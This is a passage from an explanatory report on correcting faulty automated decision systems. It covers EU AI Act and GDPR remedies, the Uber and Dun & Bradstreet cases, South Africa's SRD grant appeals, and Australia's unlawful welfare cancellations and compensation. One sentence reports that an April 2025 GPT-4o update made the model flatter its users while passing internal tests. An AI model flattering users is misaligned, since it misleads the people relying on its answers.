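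Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. This duty does not extend to the system's past decisions, so an agency could comply by replacing a faulty model while leaving thousands of wrongful refusals in place.

Article 73(6) restricts repairs after a serious incident. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could interfere with finding the cause, but it doesn't have to wait for their permission. An operator that saves the whole configuration before a rollback would preserve much of the evidence and could still act quickly.

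Data protection law does a little more to correct past errors. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and Article 19 requires the organisation to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the agency had sent a debt collector the wrong income figure for a claimant, it would have to tell the collector. But correcting the figure doesn't automatically reverse a refusal based on it.

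### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, refused to fully explain its assessment, citing trade secrets.

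The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations described earlier. If a company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see.

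The words "actually applied" create a practical problem for systems that change often. If a model refuses a claim in March and is replaced before the claimant asks for an explanation in June, an explanation generated from the new model may be wrong. The agency needs either to have saved an explanation at the time of the decision, or to know which version made the decision and still be able to run it.

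Article 86 of the AI Act will give people affected by most of the uses on the high-risk list a separate right to an explanation. They will be able to ask the organisation that made the decision to explain clearly the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right will also apply when an official makes the decision based on the system's output. It won't include a right to have the decision changed.

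### The right to human review

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, as it might for a benefits agency, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

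In *SCHUFA Holding* (Case C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation can't necessarily avoid Article 22 GDPR by describing its score as advice.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) points out that a British company, unlike an EU one, can rely on its own legitimate interests as a legal basis for such decisions. It adds that Uber's process would not necessarily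 have been legal in the UK.

Uber's €825 million fine is the most prominent recent test of Article 22. The case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers, according to the CNIL. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* quotes the Dutch regulator's decision, which found that Uber had violated the right not to be subject to automated decisions and the right to be informed.

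Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the case concerns incidents from 2018 to 2022, and that Uber suspended some drivers because its systems had flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to raise fares. Uber disputes part of the account, saying that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes suspensions for alleged fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the case concerns.

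According to Mills & Reeve, the fine is almost 2% of Uber's worldwide 2025 turnover. The GDPR allows up to 4%. Uber's appeal was pending in November 2026. Drivers receive none of the fine, but Reuters reports that a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them, so any repayment may come a decade after the first incidents.

### An appeal that couldn't consider new evidence

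A South African court ruled on what an appeal against an automated refusal must provide. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software checks their bank accounts and government databases. Accounts of the case describe thresholds and database searches, not a learned model.

If more than R624 came into an applicant's account in a month, the system could treat the money as income and refuse the grant. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar writing on allAfrica, notes that the money could be a loan or received on someone else's behalf. The bank check took priority if it conflicted with the databases.

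An applicant could appeal but could not submit new evidence, such as proof that a deposit was a loan. The appeal could only re-examine the information that had produced the refusal. It resembled a replay with unchanged inputs, which can find a fault in the software but not in the data. In the High Court judgment *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the judge records that the government conceded this limitation. He calls for an appeal that includes "a complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits".

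The High Court ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that the court found the online-only applications, the bank checks and the flawed database checks unlawful. The court also found that parts of the design had the ulterior purpose of keeping eligible people out so that the grant stayed within its budget. Unsuccessful applicants must be able to submit new evidence on appeal, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025).

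The government argued that the checks prevented fraud and mistaken payments, and that appeals corrected wrongful refusals. The number of people approved fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April 2022, when stricter rules took effect. The fall can't be attributed to the automated checks alone, because the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 that month. It later raised the limit to R624 in a settlement.

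The applicants' figures suggest that appeals corrected few errors. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants argued the database checks had a 33% error rate and 99% of appeals failed. If close to a third of refusals were wrong, a working appeals process should have overturned far more than 1% of those it reviewed.

The High Court gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025 (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). Under South African law, an appeal normally suspends the original order. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, and the government was still waiting for the ruling in late November (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

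Even if the applicants win, people refused in earlier years may get nothing. The applicants asked for different rules, higher payments and a plan to pay approved people on time. None of the specific orders listed in Twala's judgment would make the government reassess old refusals.

### Does prior approval discourage repairs?

If a company needs approval for every significant change, it may leave a known fault in place because fixing it would take months. Companies seldom use change control plans, and the research doesn't establish why. The process may put them off, they may rarely make significant changes, or they may prefer to apply for each one separately.

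The opposite argument is that companies have done harm by releasing changes without outside approval. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced the school-bus fault, and OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users. But these cases don't prove that a reviewer would have prevented the harm. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's own test results would have seen good scores. The Waymo case also supports the argument against requiring approval. The company installed its first fix within two weeks, which it could hardly have done if it had needed approval, but that fix didn't end the violations.

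To see what the answer depends on, suppose that at the claims agency a good update prevents 100 wrong decisions a day, a bad one adds 400, and staff need 60 days to tell which it is. Suppose also that a review takes 90 days, which is the FDA's target for many device applications, excluding the time the maker spends answering questions. The table shows the number of avoidable wrong decisions, assuming the review always stops a bad update.

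| Choice | If the update is good | If the update is bad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release to everyone at once | 0 | 24,000 |
| 5% canary for 60 days, then decide | 5,700 | 1,200 |
| 90-day review before release | 9,000 | 0 |

The review prevents more errors than immediate release only if at least 27% of updates are bad, and more than the canary only if at least 73% are. Real reviews also miss some faults, which weakens the case for them further. On these numbers, the canary causes the fewest wrong decisions if between 20% and 73% of updates are bad. If fewer than 20% are bad, immediate release does better.

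The calculation gives all errors equal weight and relies on staff eventually noticing them. Neither assumption holds for a device that gives a patient a fatal dose. Prior approval makes more sense where an error is irreversible or hard to detect than where an operator can find and reverse it quickly.

Existing rules already allow some shutdowns and repairs without prior approval. Under the AI Act, an operator can stop a benefits system without approval, and Article 20 requires immediate correction. The FDA generally lets a maker restore a device to its cleared specification without a new submission. Approval mainly delays repairs that change how a device performs, and a change control plan can cover the ones the maker anticipated.

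The AI Act may discourage repairs in another way. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already in service when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore postpone a major repair to keep an old system outside the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

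## An Australian welfare case from missed update to repayment

Rules on prior approval apply when an operator changes its system, but a change in the law can also make an unchanged system unlawful. In April 2022, Australia's Parliament changed the law on cancelling welfare payments, and the responsible agencies did not update their system. As a result, an automated step that had been lawful on 7 April was unlawful on 8 April.

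The system in this case is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which since July 2018 has penalised people on unemployment and similar benefits who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to do other required tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the Australian government. The first of the Ombudsman's two reports, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), describes mostly automated software that follows written business rules, not a learned model. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and is responsible for the software. Services Australia, a separate agency, pays the benefits and decides on penalties. Outside contractors, called providers, set most people's tasks and record missed ones.

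A person gets a demerit for each task they miss without a valid reason. After five demerits and an assessment by Services Australia, they can enter the Penalty Zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they get nothing for four weeks and have to apply again. In 2025 the main payment was usually between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, below the A$978 poverty line the Ombudsman cites for a single adult, so few people are likely to have had savings to live on.

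### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, an official at Services Australia had one question to answer at the third failure, which was whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the law said that the agency "must" impose the penalty. The process matched the law:

1. An official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
2. If there was none, the official recorded the failure in the computer system.
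3. The system immediately cancelled the payment.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". Before step 3, an official now also had to judge whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. The software didn't provide for this judgment, and officials didn't make it outside the software either.

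An official had just looked at the case but had decided only about the excuse, so the system made the binding decision to cancel. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful because nobody had exercised the new discretion. They were unlawful even where a careful official might have cancelled the payment anyway.

### Why nobody changed the process

DEWR believed the amendment would bring the law closer to what officials already did. It told the Ombudsman that it had neither planned nor made changes to its practice. The explanatory notes also said that the agencies' processes would stay the same, but the wording Parliament passed created a broad discretion.

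DEWR's policy team, which gave the instructions for the amendment, thought the legal team knew how the automated process worked, while the legal team thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. DEWR said afterwards that the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions". If the two teams had asked each other how a cancellation happened and what "may" required, they would have learned that the software left no room for discretion and that the process had to change.

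In April 2021 DEWR sent Services Australia a draft of the bill. It explained that changing "must" to "may" would add flexibility, but that it didn't want to change any processes at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The agencies met four days later, on 27 April. In a follow-up email, DEWR repeated that the bill would support existing processes. It said its understanding from the discussion was that Services Australia would not be affected, and offered to reassess if an impact emerged. The Ombudsman found no record of any analysis by Services Australia and no sign that the agency raised the matter again.

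Services Australia had asked what effect the wording would have, and DEWR had replied by describing what it intended. Neither agency seems to have followed a single cancellation through the software and compared each step with the draft. The bill was large and the agencies were working quickly, but that doesn't fully explain the omission, because the law took effect more than ten months after Parliament received the bill on 27 May 2021.

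DEWR also ran functional tests before each release to check whether the software's code and workflows matched the department's business rules. If the rules still called for cancellation whenever there was no excuse, software that did this would pass. The Ombudsman could not establish that the tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia's quality checks did cover whether legislation supported a decision, but the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so its checkers were unlikely to notice the problem.

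The consulting firm Deloitte later made the comparison missing from the functional tests. According to DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, Deloitte examined the legislation, the business rules and the software's logic. It finished in June 2025 and found that the logic did not match the framework's policy and legislative intent.

### From the first warning to the pause

The mismatch went unnoticed for about 17 months, until outside lawyers advising DEWR on a different issue pointed it out in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice about it and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, nearly ten months after the first warning, and received the final advice in September 2024.

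The Ombudsman did not conclude that DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But by March 2024, DEWR knew enough to act. To the Ombudsman, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it.

The pause also covered only cancellations for persistent failures. Under another provision, a person whose payment is already suspended can lose it altogether if they do not meet a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting their provider, within four weeks. After 4 July, a further 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations under that provision. DEWR paused those cancellations on 24 September 2024. The change from "must" to "may" also applied to the penalties of one or two weeks' payment, but DEWR did not pause those until 6 March 2025.

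DEWR made no public announcement in July 2024. It mentioned the problem in a data release on 28 November, the day after it briefed the Ombudsman's office. Its secretary, the department's top official, described the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025. In a letter dated 7 February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia still warned that another failure could lead to cancellation.

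### How many people lost payments

The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful cancellations for persistent failures, affecting 964 people. Some press reports give the number of people as 9,642, apparently because they misread the first report, which prints "964" followed by the footnote marker 2.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of people using the same employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty with reading and language.

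The 985 decisions came from one fault, and the system had others. By late September 2024 DEWR had identified five software errors. The first two kept people in the Penalty Zone too long and affected 1,165 people. Fixing those two errors caused the third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The fourth put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them. The fifth gave people two days too few to reconnect, because the software counted the four weeks from the wrong notice.

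### The estimate of 310,000

Cancellations for failing to reconnect are far more common than those for persistent failures. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), a joint statement with other welfare groups, reports more than 80,000 of the former in a single year before the pause. In it, the head of Economic Justice Australia, one of the groups, says its own analysis found that roughly 310,000 people had lost payments illegally.

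The statement doesn't explain the method behind this figure. The Ombudsman cites press coverage of the estimate when noting concerns about reconnection cancellations, but doesn't endorse a number. In November 2024 DEWR was still investigating how many people the two-day error had affected, and its online update of October 2026 gives no total.

A total of 310,000 is at least possible. The framework ran for just over six years before the pause on reconnection cancellations, so at 80,000 a year there would have been about 500,000 cancellations. If each person lost a payment only once, about three in five cancellations would have to be unlawful to reach 310,000. That would be plausible if something like the two-day error applied to nearly everyone, but one year's rate may not be typical of all six.

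Even then, only people who would have reconnected in the missing two days lost money because of that error. There could therefore be many more unlawful decisions than people who would have kept their payments without it.

The 45 later cancellations are also hard to interpret, because at 80,000 a year the system would have made about 18,000 reconnection cancellations between 4 July and 24 September 2024. The Ombudsman doesn't explain what made those 45 different. The figure of 310,000 is one advocacy group's estimate, and the official count of 964 covers a different provision.

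### Repayment and the dispute over it

DEWR began writing to the 964 people on 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. Its officers decided repayment case by case, based on whether the person would have kept the payment if someone had used the discretion lawfully. If so, the person received at least the income support they had missed.

By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80. They received an average of A$1,445, close to four weeks of the basic payment at 2025 rates, so most people probably got little beyond the missed benefit. DEWR had not recommended compensation for the other 313, of whom 54 had sent more information for a second review.

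The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. People who disagreed with a refusal had to find evidence about events up to three years old, although the agencies had made the error and then delayed. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan to cover rent, had to claim for them separately. The Ombudsman would have preferred DEWR to ask about all losses, including stress, before deciding how much to pay. The first letter to those affected also omitted the date of the unlawful cancellation, and the letter approving compensation omitted the amount.

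DEWR's test is also difficult to apply. Nobody considered at the time whether cancellation was appropriate, so the records may lack the facts needed to decide. A reviewer in 2025 had to work out how an official would have used their discretion. Paying the average amount to the remaining 313 people would have cost about A$452,000, but some of them may have lost little or nothing because they found work or moved to another benefit.

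DEWR had accepted every recommendation in the first report. Days after the second report, it published *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), in which it announced government funding for compensation and promised a straightforward application process. DEWR would still assess people individually, considering whether, when they lost their benefit, they had a job, earned too much to qualify or received another payment.

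Later documents address more of the criticism. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* acknowledges that the department was at fault and promises a simple process that trusts applicants. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers both direct financial loss and non-financial loss. However, people still have to apply, and the page mentions only cancellations, so it is unclear what happens to anyone who unlawfully lost one or two weeks' payment.

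### What had changed by late October 2026

Shepparton News reports that DEWR's current secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the system was complex and would take a long time to fix. On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed two penalties: cancelling payments when people failed to reconnect within four weeks, and suspending payments when people refused suitable work. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to restart them.

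In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful system tests, better guidance for officials and additional safeguards. The remaining powers to reduce or cancel payments, including the one behind the 985 decisions, stay paused until people make the decisions that require discretion. DEWR expects this in early 2027.

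Invitations to claim compensation are going out in batches from October 2026. DEWR uses its own data to identify the people most likely to be eligible, but anyone affected can apply without an invitation.

Another safeguard is still missing. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules for using technology in employment services. The rules have to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency and freedom from bias, privacy, and accessibility. Parliament set no deadline. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then waited for government-wide rules after the Robodebt inquiry. The Ombudsman noted that DEWR could have issued its own rules and revised them later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, but the framework was still a draft when cancellations resumed, four and a half years after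 the law took effect.

### Which safeguards would have caught the failures

| Failure | What would probably have caught or limited it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The law changed and the software didn't | Comparing each automated step with the new law | Shadow run, canary release, old test cases |
| Cancellations continued for ten months after the warning | A written rule for pausing when there is serious legal doubt | Rollback |
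| The pause missed related penalties | A search for every penalty with the same legal or automated step | Stopping one provision |
| Four weeks ended two days early | Test cases close to the deadline | Waiting for complaints |
| Repairs caused new penalties | A regression suite with cases in which staff remove a demerit | Testing only the original errors |
| Repayment was slow and incomplete | Repaying everyone first, or asking about all losses at the start | A better search for the affected group |

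Shadow runs and canary releases start when someone changes the system, and nobody had changed this one. An existing regression suite would have passed the software because its expected answers were based on the old law. Storing the relevant law with each test case, as suggested earlier, would have let staff find the answers that went out of date on 8 April 2022.

New answers might not have been enough to detect this fault, because a test that compares only outcomes would accept a cancellation whenever cancellation was a reasonable result. The test also has to check that an official decided whether to cancel. Complete decision records would have shown that a person decided about the excuse but not about the cancellation, but someone would still have had to know that the second decision was necessary.

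Rollback could not have helped, because every earlier version had the same fault. The only quick remedy was to stop the cancellations. If the 985 decisions were spread evenly over 27 months, there were about 37 a month. At the average repayment, a pause would have cost about A$53,000 a month, some of it paid to people who would have lost the payment lawfully anyway. At the same rate of decisions, the ten-month delay led to about 360 more unlawful cancellations, over 100 of them after DEWR had the draft advice.

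Adding a human reviewer also works only if the software waits for the reviewer's decision. An official was already involved in each of these cases, but recording that the person had no excuse triggered the cancellation. The new decision-makers will need enough information to judge a person's circumstances. The Ombudsman found that providers gave Services Australia too little information for its existing assessments and investigations.

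It is less certain that the Digital Protections Framework would have prevented the fault. The Ombudsman thinks the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk. But DEWR believed that many of them already existed, so the framework would have helped only if it made staff test the software against the law. Duggan says DEWR and Services Australia have since adopted a protocol for changes in legislation. It sets out each agency's role and when they must consult each other. But the agencies did consult each other in 2021, so the protocol will help only if someone also traces real cases through the software.

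Every cancellation for persistent failures after 8 April 2022 had the same defect, so the affected group was comparatively easy to find and better search tools would have saved little time. DEWR could have returned the missed payments first and then asked people about other losses, although it would have paid some people who were no longer entitled to support.
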